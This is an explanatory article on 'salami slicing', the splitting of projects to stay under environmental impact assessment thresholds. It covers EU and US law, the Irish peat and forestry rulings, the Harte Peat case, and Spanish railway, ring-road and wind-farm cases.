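# Project splitting and cumulative assessment under environmental impact assessment thresholds

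## How environmental impact assessment thresholds work

An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study of a project's likely effects on the environment, which the developer must produce and the public can read before the authorities approve the project. Many laws require an EIA only when the project passes a threshold, a size or quantity at which the legal duty begins, such as 25 hectares for a quarry. Project splitting means dividing what is in substance one project into parts and seeking approval for each separately, which can bring every part under the threshold. British and Irish lawyers usually call this salami slicing, and American lawyers call it segmentation. Courts and legislatures in Europe, the United States and Chile have each developed ways to deal with it. The problem has recently arisen in AI law too, where some duties begin at a set amount of computation and developers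 often train a model in several stages.

### What an assessment costs

Article 1 of the European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2014), usually called the EIA Directive, sets out the steps of an EIA. The developer writes a report. The authority consults the public and other public bodies, examines the information received, reaches a reasoned conclusion about the project's significant effects, and incorporates that conclusion into its permit decision. The report must describe the project, the state of the environment without it, its likely effects, the reasonable alternatives the developer studied, and the measures for avoiding or reducing harm. The authority must take all this into account, but the Directive does not oblige it to refuse a harmful project.

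The time assessments take is better documented than their financial cost. Consultants collected figures from all 27 member states for the European Commission's *Collection of information and data* (2024). The report stage took longest almost everywhere, with national averages from one month in Slovenia to 18 months in Latvia. One Flemish case lasted 46 months. Public consultation usually added a month or two, and the authority's reasoned conclusion another two to four. The figures are rough because several states reported legal deadlines instead of measured durations.

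Costs are harder to establish. Twelve of the 27 states, including Germany and Spain, could not give an average for the direct cost of an EIA. The list of contents shows that the money goes on expert surveys, a study of alternatives, measures to reduce harm, and monitoring afterwards. The developer also pays interest on land and loans while waiting, and risks a court challenge from objectors.

Much of the cost of an assessment probably does not depend on project size, so a threshold makes a developer's costs jump at the limit. If projects under 50 hectares are exempt, a 51-hectare project needs a full assessment while a 49-hectare project needs none. The developer of the larger project will be tempted to reduce it by a hectare or two, which is fairly harmless. A developer with 90 hectares cannot reduce the project that much but can divide it into two applications, each below the limit. This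 requires a second set of papers and creates a risk that a court will annul a permit during construction. Splitting saves money when the assessment, including the delay, would cost more than the extra paperwork and the legal risk.

### The European scheme

Under the basic duty in Article 2(1), member states must make sure that projects likely to have significant effects "by virtue, inter alia, of their nature, size or location" undergo an assessment before they get consent. The duty sets no numerical threshold. Article 4 then sorts projects into two lists.

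Projects on the first list, Annex I, always need an EIA. Some entries have no size limit, so a motorway or a nuclear power station qualifies whatever its dimensions. Others do:

| Project | Size at which an EIA is automatic |
|---|---|
| Thermal power station | heat output of 300 megawatts or more |
| Airport | basic runway length of 2,100 metres or more |
| New road of four or more lanes | 10 kilometres or more in a continuous length |
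| Quarry or open-cast mine | site of more than 25 hectares |
| Peat extraction | site of more than 150 hectares |
| Pig farm | more than 3,000 places for production pigs over 30 kg |

Under the last entry in Annex I, an extension needs an automatic EIA only if it meets the threshold "in itself". If a 30-hectare quarry grows by 20 hectares, the extension is below the 25-hectare threshold and falls under Annex II instead. A quarry could therefore grow a good deal without needing another automatic EIA by splitting its expansion into stages.

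The second list, Annex II, is much longer. It includes urban development, wind farms, holiday villages, deforestation and smaller versions of many Annex I projects. For Annex II projects, each member state can examine projects case by case, set thresholds or other criteria, or do both. Deciding whether a particular project needs an EIA is called screening. A state may set one threshold below which projects need neither screening nor an EIA, and a higher one above which they need an EIA without screening. An official must screen projects that fall between the two.

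Which of these zones a project falls in makes a large difference to its developer. According to the European Commission study, about 95% of the Annex II projects that authorities screened between 2017 and 2022 did not need an EIA. (The study gives identical screening figures for Poland and Portugal, surely an error, so the 95% is best read as "nearly all".) A project that drops from Annex I into screening therefore goes from certainly needing an EIA to having roughly a one in twenty chance of needing one, although the chance must be higher than average for a project just under the limit. National practice varies a great deal. Sweden required an EIA in 54% of its cases in 2022, and Austria in none of 33. Greece uses thresholds alone for Annex II and has no screening, so no official considers whether a project below the threshold needs an EIA.

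Annex III lists the criteria that authorities must take into account when they screen projects and when they set thresholds. According to the European Commission's guide to the case law, *Environmental Impact Assessment of Projects* (2022), a 1997 amendment introduced these criteria. They have since included cumulation with other projects, along with pollution, the use of natural resources and the sensitivity of the location. A state that considers only a project's size ignores most of these criteria, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled against size-only thresholds in a case about Irish peat and forestry.

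A further amendment in 2014 tightened the screening procedure. The developer must now send the authority a description of "the whole project". The authority has 90 days to decide, except in unusual cases, and must publish its main reasons whether or not it requires an EIA. The amendment also defined the EIA process and set a minimum of 30 days for consulting the public, neither of which the Directive had before. It widened the EIA report to cover climate change and the risk of disasters, and required states to set penalties.

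The most interesting changes for splitting are in the wording of Annex III. The first criterion used to be the size of the project and is now the size and design of the "whole project", which helps an authority that suspects it is seeing only part of a project. But "cumulation with other projects" became cumulation with "other existing and/or approved projects", which is narrower. If a developer files two halves of a project on the same day, neither half is existing or approved. The European Union text also has no express ban on splitting and no rule for telling where one project ends and the next begins. It defines a project as construction works, "other installations or schemes" and other interventions in the landscape, and leaves the courts to decide where the boundaries between projects lie.

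The treatment of extensions may soon change. In December 2025 the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation on speeding-up environmental assessments* (2025), which left changes to the directives themselves outside its scope. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, went further in its draft of 9 June 2026. According to *Call for caution* (2026), a briefing that urges governments to reject the text, the draft would let an Annex I project expand without an EIA if the additional effects were unlikely to be significant, which would make it easier to expand projects in stages. The Brussels Times' *EU moves to streamline environmental checks for some projects* (2026) reported that the governments agreed a negotiating position at the end of September, with longer deadlines than the Commission had wanted and a closed list of "strategic projects" entitled to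 faster procedures. Parliament adopted its own position in November, and the two institutions still have to agree on a final text.

### The American scheme

The United States has no counterpart to Annex I. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement for "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". The requirement applies only if there is a federal action, such as a permit or a grant that gives an agency real control over the project, and its effects are significant. NEPA does not cover a private development that needs nothing from the federal government, however large it is. Like the EU directive, NEPA prescribes a procedure, and the agency may still approve a harmful project once it has studied the harm.

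Agencies review projects at three levels. The fullest review is the environmental impact statement. If an agency is unsure whether the effects will be significant, it writes a much shorter environmental assessment. The agency then either issues a finding of no significant impact, which ends the review, or decides to prepare the full statement. Behimer and Courchesne point out in *NEPA Without CEQ* that most projects never get a full statement. The lightest level is the categorical exclusion, a class of actions that normally needs neither document because the agency has decided in advance that they do little harm.

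Size limits apply again at this lowest level. The Energy Policy Act of 2005, for instance, presumes an exclusion for certain oil and gas works on federal land that disturb less than five acres, provided that the total disturbance on the lease does not exceed 150 acres and the agency has already analysed the site under NEPA. Without the 150-acre limit, an operator could use the exclusion repeatedly to clear a whole lease in pieces of less than five acres. The limit is an aggregation rule, meaning a written rule that specifies which projects or quantities must be added together before they are compared with a threshold.

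Splitting therefore takes a different form in America, where a developer or an agency can divide a project so that each piece looks insignificant, or so that the federal piece looks small and the rest looks private. Agencies have long had to review "connected actions", those that depend closely on one another, in a single document. That duty also stood in government-wide regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, until the Council withdrew them with effect from 11 April 2025. Behimer and Courchesne describe agencies now working from the statute, the case law and their own procedures, many of which they are rewriting.

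### Ninety hectares in two applications

Suppose a country requires an EIA for housing schemes of more than 50 hectares and does not screen smaller ones. A developer who owns 90 hectares of farmland plans to build on all of it and files two applications for 45 hectares each.

The authority, or later a court, can treat the two applications as one project if it finds that they are really a single scheme. Under this single-project test, it adds 45 and 45 to get 90, and the developer must carry out an EIA for the whole. Deciding whether the halves are a single scheme is the difficult part, because they may share an owner but not a road, or the reverse, and the authority or court must decide which of those facts count.

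In a cumulative assessment, the authority examines the joint effects of separate applications, such as the traffic from both halves on the same junction. It does not add their areas together, so neither application crosses the 50-hectare threshold. For this reason, Local Government Lawyer, a British trade publication, calls it generally narrower than treating two developments as one, which can trigger an EIA that each would have escaped alone. Cumulative assessment can still lead to an EIA, but only if an official screens the 45-hectare applications and finds the joint effects significant, and in the invented country no official screens them. It is also weaker when the second application arrives after the first has its permit, because the authority can count the first half's effects but can no longer ask for a different layout there.

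The legislature can also redesign the threshold by adding an aggregation rule. Lowering the threshold alone achieves little, because under a 20-hectare limit the developer can file five applications for 18 hectares each. An aggregation rule might add together all adjoining land on which the authority has permitted building in the past five years (the look-back period), so that the second application counts as 90 hectares. The authority can apply this rule without inquiring into the developer's plans. However, the rule also combines projects by unrelated neighbours, and it misses a developer who waits six years between applications.

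A more drastic redesign replaces thresholds with case-by-case examination of every project. *Project splitting in environmental impact assessment* (Enríquez de Salamanca, 2016) recommends this, along with specific prohibitions on splitting. It would remove the abrupt change in requirements at the size limit, but officials would have to examine many projects to find the few that need an EIA. Flanders screened 13,366 projects in 2022 and required an EIA for 34 of them. Romania screened 9,277 in the same year and required an EIA for 909. A government with few planning officers therefore has a good reason to prefer a threshold.

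### Splitting and phasing

The two applications for 45 hectares look the same whatever the developer's reason for filing them. The developer may want to avoid the EIA, but the bank may be willing to lend for the second half only when the first has sold, or a municipal boundary may cross the site. Large developments often follow a master plan and go ahead in phases, as Energy Central's *Environmental Impact Assessment* observes, and disputes about salami slicing are almost inevitable. Growth in stages is common, and many later stages are assessed. Changes and extensions to already authorised Annex II projects accounted for 7,124 EIAs in the European figures for 2017 to 2022, more than any other category except infrastructure.

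Writers implicitly disagree about whether the definition of salami slicing should include motive. Estates Gazette's *The court, on a challenge to a negative screening direction* calls it a tactic, which implies a purpose. Pouikli and Tsakalogianni (2022) also use that word in their title, *Criteria for Identifying Splitting of Projects (Salami-Slicing) Tactic*, but define it as dividing larger projects into smaller units before or during the EIA procedure, without mentioning motive. Enríquez de Salamanca thinks lawmakers have focused too much on deliberate avoidance, when splitting is more common than people admit and happens for many reasons. For deciding whether to assess the whole 90 hectares, the definition without motive seems better because the farmland disappears either way, though motive matters more in deciding whether to punish the developer.

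The developer could build in phases without dividing the assessment, by putting all 90 hectares through one EIA and then building 45 at a time. But the design of the second half may still be uncertain, and under Article 8a of the Directive the authority must be satisfied that an EIA's conclusions are still up to date when it grants consent. The developer might have to repeat an early assessment of the second phase ten years later, so an honest developer can have good reason to leave that phase out at first. An innocent explanation is much harder to find when the developer had already designed the second phase, the first makes little sense without it, and nobody ever assesses the two together.

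## Ireland: peat and forestry projects kept below the size limit

In the 1990s, Irish law required an EIA for peat extraction covering 50 hectares or more, and officials did not have to examine anything smaller. The European Commission thought this breached the original 1985 EIA Directive and, after seven years of correspondence, sued Ireland in December 1996. The European Court of Justice ruled mostly against Ireland in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999). Irish judges were still applying the judgment to peat companies in 2024.

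### What happened below the limits

Peat extraction was one of several activities in dispute. Land reclamation, which here means converting land to another use such as pasture, needed an EIA from 100 hectares, as did turning uncultivated land over to intensive farming. For new forest the limit was 200 hectares until the government cut it to 70 in 1996. All these thresholds were absolute, so a project below the limit needed no EIA, whatever its location or effect on the land. For extracting stone, gravel, sand and clay, however, the limit was 5 hectares, and the local council could still require an EIA for a smaller project if it thought significant effects were likely. The Commission pointed to this contrast, and it is hard to see why the limit for peat should have been ten times higher than the limit for gravel.

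Peat extraction does much of its damage early, because the operator has to drain the bog first. Drainage dries out the mosses that form the peat, and dry-ground plants and then trees replace them. The bog also shrinks and begins to slope, so water runs off it even faster. The Commission called these effects irreversible.

The clearest example was Clonfinane, a 187-hectare bog in County Tipperary. The National Parks and Wildlife Service had surveyed the site in 1983, and its scientific interest was well known. Extraction began in 1994 on an area below 50 hectares, so the operator needed no EIA. In July 1996 the Commission approved 344,000 ecus (the forerunner of the euro) to preserve Clonfinane and the neighbouring bog. When somebody asked that year whether the extraction needed an EIA, it already covered more than 50 hectares. If the authorities compare a project with the limit only at the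 start, the operator can dig drains and expand past the limit before anyone notices.

A 1996 survey for Ireland's Heritage Council counted 59 new reclamation sites in the Burren, an expanse of limestone pavement in County Clare. The sites totalled 256 hectares, and 31 of them lay in proposed conservation areas. Bulldozers had levelled the pavement to make pasture, destroying holy wells and ancient field systems. The average site covered a little over 4 hectares, far below the 100-hectare limit, so the landowners had no need to split their projects. The Commission did not allege a common plan, but complained that many small, individually lawful projects had together destroyed a large area without any EIA.

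Ireland did not dispute that no peat project had ever undergone an EIA, although at least 49 companies were producing peat and new machines had made small-scale extraction profitable.

### The three-year forestry rule

Irish law did contain a safeguard against splitting new forest projects. Under the 1996 regulations, applicants had to add to the proposed planting any adjacent area they had planted, or had paid others to plant, in the previous three years. If the total exceeded 70 hectares, they needed an EIA. A landowner who planted 40 hectares in 1997 and applied to plant another 40 next door in 1999 would therefore have needed an EIA, because the total was 80 hectares.

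Like any aggregation rule with a look-back period, this one was easy to apply, but developers could easily avoid it by waiting until the period ended. They could also avoid it by leaving a strip of unplanted land between plantations. More seriously, the rule counted only one applicant's trees, and the Commission concentrated on this gap.

Pettigo Plateau, a blanket bog of about 2,097 hectares on the border with Northern Ireland, shows how wide that gap was. Thirty developers planting 70 hectares each could have covered the whole plateau without one EIA. The actual planting was much more limited. Some of it was funded by public grants, none of it exceeded the limit, and Ireland said that it affected only a very small area. The grants still matter because when the state pays every landowner in a district to plant trees, unrelated neighbours are quite likely to plant side by side at the same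 time without coordinating.

### Ireland's defence

Ireland mainly argued that the Commission had not proved any abuse. It said the Directive expressly allowed thresholds and the Court had accepted them in two earlier cases, so a theoretical possibility of misuse could not make them unlawful. It added that only the 1997 amendment required member states to consider cumulation, and that this amendment came after the Commission had sued.

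Ireland also challenged the Commission's evidence, with some justification. The Burren survey was unpublished and incomplete, and the sites it covered made up less than 1% of the Burren's 30,000 hectares. The Commission had given just one example of a harmful peat project below the limit. It had cited two reports on forestry and water pollution without attaching either, and one was not yet final.

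Ireland's argument about cost concerned small producers. It said that the 50-hectare limit separated commercial extraction from the traditional cutting of turf by rural households for their own use. An EIA for a very small area of bog would cost more than the turf was worth, so requiring one would in effect end the practice. The worry was reasonable, but it justifies a limit of only a few hectares, perhaps ten, because a household needs far less than 50 hectares of bog to heat its home.

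Finally, Ireland relied on its other conservation laws. It argued that the government could designate a valuable bog as a protected site, and that Clonfinane showed only that such measures were necessary. Ireland accepted that it could have set different thresholds but had not thought doing so necessary.

### The Court's answer

The Court held that the lack of proof did not defeat the Commission's case, because the alleged breach lay in how Ireland had written the Directive into national law, not in the results of that law. If the wording allowed projects with likely significant effects to escape an EIA, the wording itself was a breach. The Commission did not have to wait for harm, particularly under a directive meant to prevent pollution at source. For the same reason, it did not matter that some of the evidence consisted of complaints that nobody had yet investigated.

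The Court did not require proof of actual abuse, which is probably the most useful part of the judgment for anyone trying to control splitting. A project below the threshold produces no EIA and often few other records, and the Commission had told the Court that evidence about such projects was hard to obtain. Requiring proof of abuse would have made the worst-designed thresholds the hardest to challenge. The Burren and Pettigo examples were sufficient because they only had to illustrate what Irish law permitted.

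The Court then found two faults in the thresholds for peat, new forest and land reclamation. One was that they measured only size. On this point the Court relied on *Kraaijeveld*, its 1996 ruling about dyke works in the Netherlands, which Ireland had also cited. Article 4(2) of the Directive gave member states discretion to set thresholds, but the basic duty in Article 2(1) limited that discretion, because that duty depends on a project's nature and location as well as its size. A small project can do great harm in a sensitive place, and planting trees on living blanket bog destroys the bog at any scale. The Court thought Ireland could easily have avoided the problem, for example by setting different thresholds for different kinds of project or location. It also rejected the argument based on other conservation laws, since the Directive does not exclude an area merely because other European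 rules protect it.

The other fault was the lack of protection against splitting. The Court again started from *Kraaijeveld*. Thresholds are meant to help an authority decide whether a given project needs an EIA, and a state may not use them to exempt whole classes of project in advance. Whether it has done so depends on all the projects of that kind that could arise in the country, not on the features of any single project. If in practice they all escape EIA, the state has exceeded its discretion, unless the excluded projects taken together are unlikely to have significant effects. The Court held that a size limit alone leads to this result when the state does not also ensure that its purpose "would not be circumvented by the splitting of projects".

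This reasoning applied almost exactly to peat extraction, because no peat projects had undergone an EIA. The Court found that the clearances in the Burren, taken together, were likely to have had significant environmental effects. The forestry rule failed because different developers could plant close to one another while each planted no more than 70 hectares over three years.

That last finding goes beyond ordinary splitting. Thirty independent neighbours who each plant a wood have not divided a project, since they never shared one. In a single paragraph, the Court treated both splitting and the cumulative effect of separate projects as ways of defeating the Directive. Ireland therefore lost on forestry even though its rule dealt fairly well with one landowner planting in stages. To be safe under this judgment, a state has to consider the combined effect of unrelated developers' projects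 as well as evasion by one developer. The Court set no test for identifying a single project and no look-back period, and it left each member state to choose its own method.

The Court rejected the Commission's complaint about sheep farming in the west of Ireland. The Commission said that 60,000 hectares of semi-natural land, more than 200 times the area of the Burren clearances, had been turned over to intensive sheep farming and were being seriously degraded. It suggested using the number of animals per hectare to decide when an EIA was necessary. Ireland answered that it would be absurd to make a farmer seek consent for every increase in the flock, especially on common land where several farmers have grazing rights. The Court accepted that sheep numbers had grown without restraint, encouraged by subsidies, and that this might harm the environment. But the Commission had not shown that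 Irish sheep farming was a "project" as the Directive defines the word, and a duty to assess projects together does not cover harm from other activities.

### The lower limits

Ireland lowered its peat limits by regulation in 2001. *The Environmental Protection Agency v Harte Peat Ltd* (Faherty, 2024), an Irish Court of Appeal decision, traces the change to the European ruling and sets out the current law. The old 50-hectare figure survives in a separate 1992 statute, under which commercial operators above that size also need a licence from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the national regulator.

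| New or extended extraction area | What the operator needs | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 hectares | Nothing, unless the effects call for an EIA or a habitats assessment | Local council |
| 10 to 30 hectares | Planning permission, and an EIA if significant effects are likely | Local council |
| 30 to 50 hectares | Planning permission and an EIA | Local council |
| More than 50 hectares | Planning permission, an EIA and an EPA licence | Local council and EPA |

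For peat, these rules address most of the Court's criticism. The automatic limit is lower, and the authority can require an EIA for a project below it after considering the site. An operator who divides 60 hectares into three parts of 20 can no longer avoid scrutiny entirely.

The new limits were hard to apply because most of the industry already existed. Extraction that had begun lawfully without permission before January 2002 kept its exemption until a 2011 Act withdrew it wherever an EIA or a habitats assessment was necessary. Some operators claimed to have been cutting since before October 1964, when the Irish planning system began, and argued that they needed no permission at all. In 2019 the government made regulations to take commercial peat extraction out of the planning system and leave it to the EPA alone, but the High Court struck them down within the year after a challenge by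 the campaign group Friends of the Irish Environment. For a long time, therefore, operators could argue with some plausibility that the new limits did not apply to old bogs. The High Court judge who first heard the Harte Peat case called the state's approach to regulation piecemeal and ineffective, and she blamed the company less for that reason.

### One bog, dug in stages

Harte Peat supplies the wet peat that Irish mushroom growers use. In 2019 it applied to the EPA for a licence covering 73 hectares, of which it proposed to dig about 49. The EPA eventually refused to consider the application because the company had no planning permission, and in March 2021 the agency asked the High Court for an injunction to stop the digging.

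At that time the company was extracting peat from 26.5 hectares, which the court papers call Area G. Across a road lay Area F, where it had extracted peat from 2009 until the peat ran out in 2015. Ecologically the two areas formed a single bog with common drainage, and the company owned 67 hectares of it. The company's site was therefore above 50 hectares if the court counted both areas, but well below if it counted only Area G. The company also had two other adjoining bog areas about ten kilometres away, which drained into the same river.

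The High Court added the areas together in 2022. It reasoned that the sites did not have to touch, that drained land counted as well as dug land, and that counting only the land being dug at the time would defeat the purpose of the law. The Court of Appeal reversed this in July 2024. Faherty read the statute as allowing the EPA to get an injunction only against an activity that "is being carried on", and the only extraction in March 2021 was on 26.5 hectares. The EPA's lawyer had warned that this reading would let an operator move from one area to the next and stay below the threshold indefinitely.

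Faherty accepted that the EPA could have succeeded by showing that Harte Peat had successively divided its land into pieces below the threshold, in a way that suggested an attempt to avoid the EPA's supervision. The EPA had not shown this. The requirement is harder to meet than the one in the 1999 judgment, where the Commission won without proving that anybody had abused the limits. This is partly because the 1999 case tested a government's legislation, while the EPA sought an order against a particular business. Still, a rule that a state must prevent splitting is of limited use to a regulator that has to prove a pattern of evasion site by site.

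Harte Peat won the point, but in the same judgment the Court of Appeal held that the company's operations needed an EIA and therefore planning permission, whatever had happened on the land before 1964. The company could not lawfully resume digging without that permission.

The Irish parliament then amended the statute through the *Environment (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 2026* (Irish Statute Book, 2026), so that a court can make an order about an activity that "has been, is being or is likely to be carried on or continued". According to Agriland's *Enforcement action on illegal peat extraction 'not being taken'* (2026), the amendment came into force on 8 May 2026, and the EPA considers it particularly helpful where there is evidence of project splitting.

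The amendment is much looser than the old forestry rule. It sets no look-back period and does not say whether past and present sites must adjoin, so the courts will have to decide whether a bog exhausted in 2015 still counts towards the 50 hectares. Carol Nolan, an independent member of parliament, told the prime minister that producers below 30 hectares feared that past and potential extraction would push them over the licensing threshold, as Agriland's *'Economic madness' to import peat* reported. She expected mushroom growers to end up buying imported peat at about twice the price. The fear may be exaggerated, since a producer working 20 hectares would need another 30 of past or planned extraction to reach the limit. But the Act does not rule out that outcome, and a fixed look-back period would have given small firms more certainty.

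### Enforcement below 50 hectares

The EPA's *Large Scale Illegal Peat Extraction*, published in June 2025, found that illegal commercial extraction was widespread. The agency was investigating 38 operations in seven counties, including nine in Offaly and eight in Westmeath, and had carried out 170 inspections between 2021 and 2024. Court actions had stopped extraction at several sites. The EPA had sent the seven councils 38 formal notices asking for enforcement plans.

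*Illegal peat extraction causing catastrophic damage*, by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, reported that many operators had responded to the EPA by reducing their sites to below 50 hectares. It gave no number, and the judges in Harte Peat's case found no such pattern proved, so it is hard to know how common the practice is. Operators do have a clear incentive to shrink their sites. One who goes from 60 hectares to 45 still needs planning permission and an EIA, but the EPA can no longer act directly, and the matter falls to a local council that will probably do nothing. The old EIA threshold now determines which body enforces the rules, and operators seem to stay below it for much the same reason as before.

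The Irish Times reported that several councils said they lacked the planning staff, lawyers and money for cases they expected to be long and expensive. All 38 sites were below 50 hectares, the newspaper added. The minister for local government has promised a regional authority to bring the cases on the councils' behalf, but has not given a date. There is also political resistance. Michael Fitzmaurice, a member of parliament from the west of Ireland, argued on RTÉ that growers would need peat until somebody found an alternative.

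On 4 June 2026 the European Commission decided to take Ireland to the Court of Justice again, with a different complaint from the one it made in 1996. The *June infringements package* (2026) accepts that Ireland changed its legislation after the 1999 ruling but objects that Ireland did not then enforce it. It credits Ireland with halting extraction by the state-owned company Bord na Móna and with the EPA's action against private sites above 50 hectares. According to the Commission, the problem remains especially at sites below 50 hectares, where significant cutting continues without permission or an EIA and the local authorities do not act.

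The two lawsuits concern different failures. In the 1990s, an operator with 45 hectares of bog could skip the EIA without breaking Irish law, so more inspections would not have helped. Today the same operator would be breaking the law, and lowering the threshold further would not affect someone who already ignores it. The Harte Peat injunction partly reflects the older problem of weak law, because the regulator did act but the wording of its powers was inadequate.

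On 24 June 2026, the EPA told a parliamentary committee that it had now made 226 inspections and had confirmed extraction at six more bogs, Agriland reported. That brought the total to 44. The Irish Times' *Illegal peat extraction in 44 bogs countrywide* (2026) noted that only one council, Longford, had taken action. It had drawn up a convincing plan and begun to enforce it. The EPA had still not issued binding directions to the other six councils, although it called them the logical next step. The first European case took almost three years from application to judgment, so the councils may have to deal with the EPA's directions well before the Court rules on the second.

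## Spain: a railway, a ring road and a survey of how projects are split

The European court's Irish judgment of 1999 dealt with the wording of national thresholds. Two later rulings by the court dealt with specific public works in Spain, a short stretch of coastal railway and Madrid's ring road, so the judges could compare the parts with the whole project. Spanish courts have also decided many disputes about divided wind farms and roads, and they have been more tolerant of division than the European court, at least for transport.

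### A short section of a long railway

The 251-kilometre railway from Valencia to Tarragona is part of the Mediterranean corridor, which runs up Spain's east coast to the French border. The Spanish authorities decided to add a second track along the 13.2 kilometres between Las Palmas and Oropesa and to adapt that section for speeds of up to 220 kilometres an hour. Within that section, they also moved 7.64 kilometres of the line by up to 800 metres to bypass the town of Benicasim. They did not carry out an EIA for the works. The European Commission received a complaint in May 1999 and sued Spain two years later. The Court of Justice ruled against Spain in its *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 16 September 2004*.

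The Directive at that time required an EIA for any new line "for long-distance railway traffic", whatever its length. Dividing the line could still make each section look like a local railway. Spain argued that this section was not for long-distance traffic because it connected two towns only 13.2 kilometres apart.

Spain mainly argued that it was improving an existing line. Spanish law required an EIA only for long-distance lines with a new route, and Spain thought a second track did little harm beyond what the first had already done. It also pointed to Benicasim's 1992 development plan, which had set aside land for the bypass after an impact assessment and a public inquiry. It said the authorities had acted in good faith and had even held an inquiry into a 754.5-metre viaduct before the works were finished.

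The Court held that doubling a track was enough to require an EIA, even where the new track ran beside the old one, because it could cause considerable noise and have lasting effects on wildlife, soil and landscape. The need for an EIA was even clearer for the new route around Benicasim. On the argument about distance, the Court considered the whole line from Valencia to Tarragona, which would make 19 local railways if divided into 13.2-kilometre sections. It reasoned that if each section counted only by its own length, the authorities could "split up a long-distance project into successive shorter sections" and avoid an EIA for the whole and for every part.

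The Court did not need to decide whether Spain had divided the line to avoid an EIA, and did not find that it had, because it treated good faith as irrelevant to whether a state had met its obligations. The 1992 plan gave Spain a stronger argument, since the bypass was probably the most disruptive part of the works, but the plan covered only Benicasim and the works went well beyond the town. The viaduct inquiry was inadequate because the public received the information after construction had begun.

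The Court used the 251 kilometres only to decide what kind of project the section was. The Commission had confirmed that its case concerned only the 13.2-kilometre section, so Spain's breach was its failure to carry out an EIA for that section. An authority that assessed 19 sections one after another would apparently comply with this ruling, even if it never compared routes for the whole line or added up the sections' effects.

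The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) went further in *Commission v Spain* (2011), a case about the M-501, a road near Madrid that Spain had widened in sections. It found against Spain again. Ghirxi (2023), in the University of Malta dissertation *Examining ‘Salami-Slicing’ in Environmental Impact Assessment*, lists two faults in that case: some sections had no EIA, and nobody had assessed the road's overall effects.

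### Fifteen projects on one ring road

In the 2000s, Madrid set out to rebuild nearly all of the M-30, an urban ring road, under a scheme called Madrid calle 30. The city divided the scheme into 15 sub-projects and handled each separately. The Madrid region's rules required an EIA for work on more than five kilometres of existing road. Only one of the 15 sub-projects exceeded that length, although the scheme as a whole was well over it.

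In January 2005 a city councillor approved several of the projects, which would put stretches of the M-30 in tunnels. The environmental group Ecologistas en Acción asked a Madrid court to annul the approval, and the judge referred questions to the CJEU. *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008) does not make clear whether the city had assessed even the one sub-project longer than five kilometres. The Madrid judge asked whether the studies in the city's files could replace a formal EIA, which suggests that the tunnels had not had one.

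The city said it had never meant to avoid the Directive. It argued that the Directive's lists of projects covered motorways, express roads and roads but not urban roads, and that every national authority that reviewed the scheme had read them the same way. It also said the scheme would reduce congestion and accidents without adding capacity. However, estimates before the Madrid judge showed traffic rising by nearly 25%.

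The Court rejected the argument about urban roads, because a motorway or express road can run through a city. It held that rebuilding a road on a large enough scale can count as constructing one. Any environmental benefits of the scheme were irrelevant to whether it needed an EIA, and the authority had to consider the traffic on the finished road as well as the building works. The Court also repeated the rule from the Irish case against splitting projects, and this time applied it to a specific group of projects.

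The Court then told the Madrid judge to decide whether the projects belonged together by looking in particular at their geographical proximity, similarities and interactions. These factors are the start of a single-project test, which the 1999 judgment had lacked. The answer seems easy for the M-30, since the tunnels were close together on the same road and carried the same traffic. The factors help less with two wind farms a few kilometres apart that share a substation, because the Court did not say how much weight each factor deserves or whether one can make up for another. Nor did it mention the developer's motive, the ownership of the projects or the time between them, though "in particular" leaves room for a judge to consider these too.

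The CJEU left the outcome to the Madrid judge, who had several things to decide:

- whether the M-30 was a motorway or express road, which would make an EIA automatic
- if it was not, whether the works were still likely to have significant effects
- whether to treat the projects together
- whether the city's existing studies met the minimum requirements for an EIA.

Enríquez de Salamanca, in a summary reproduced by Ghirxi, writes that the ruling "forced a further EIA", but the European judges did not themselves order one. The ruling came three and a half years after the approval. In *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment*, the campaign group Transport & Environment welcomed the precedent but thought it of little use to the M-30, which was almost complete.

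The European institutions may have had more immediate influence through funding than through the courts, because a lender can withhold money while the developer still needs it, whereas a court that rules on a nearly finished tunnel can do little about its design. A member of the European Parliament asked the Commission whether the European Investment Bank had lifted its suspension of the city's loan for the tunnels (European Parliament, 2008). The member assumed that the bank had suspended the loan at the Commission's prompting.

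### Four ways of dividing a project

For his 2016 study, Enríquez de Salamanca examined literature, legislation, court judgments and administrative practice, mainly in Spain. His list of the main judgments, which Ghirxi reproduces with a short summary of each, contains five European rulings and 19 Spanish ones. In the Spanish cases, developers had divided projects by stage, territory, component or responsible authority, for reasons that varied with the method.

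| Division by | Example | Reason for dividing | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | A motorway | Budgets and the order of priorities | The division was acceptable |
| Territory | A wind farm across two Spanish regions | A regional boundary ran through the site | The wind farm was one project |
| Component | Wind turbines and their power line | The EIA law lists them under different headings | The developer must not assess them separately |
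| Authority | Water works | Regional and local bodies had separate powers | Successive assessments were not allowed |

Division by stage is the easiest to justify. In a case about an electricity substation, Spain's Supreme Court pointed out that some projects are too large or expensive to process all at once. It thought judges should decide case by case whether a division was fraudulent splitting or legitimate partial action, mainly by asking whether it looked like an artificial way to avoid conditions or followed from progressive planning.

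That approach does not fit well with the European rulings. A government that builds a railway in sections because parliament votes the money yearly has an honest reason and would probably pass the Spanish test. The same sections could still fail the European test if they were close together, similar and dependent on one another. The Spanish test is fairer to the developer, but it can leave the combined effects unexamined when nobody has been dishonest. Malta's regulations avoid this problem by defining fragmentation without reference to purpose, as "piecemeal splitting of a project into smaller developments" that impedes a proper evaluation of the whole.

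The harm done by splitting a project in good faith also depends on whether each part has its own EIA. In another motorway case, the Supreme Court found no rule against dividing large-scale works and noted that all the parts had gone through the EIA procedure. In such cases the public still gets studies of the parts but loses the overview of the whole project, whereas on the M-30 it risked getting neither.

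Dividing a project by component can hide effects even when the developer carries out an EIA. For example, a developer can assess wind turbines alone and leave the power line they need for a later application. In one such case, a regional court held that the turbines were only part of a wind farm because they could not operate by themselves. The EIA therefore had to cover the power line and substation, along with the cumulative effects of other installations already there.

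To decide whether neighbouring groups of turbines were one project, judges often looked at the cables and access roads. One regional court treated several groups as a single wind farm because they all used one transformer station. Another accepted five parts as separate because each had its own access and its own line to the substation, which it needed because of the terrain. The Supreme Court reached a similar result for three wind farms. These facts are easy to check, but a developer can also arrange them, for example by building a second access road if that costs less than an EIA.

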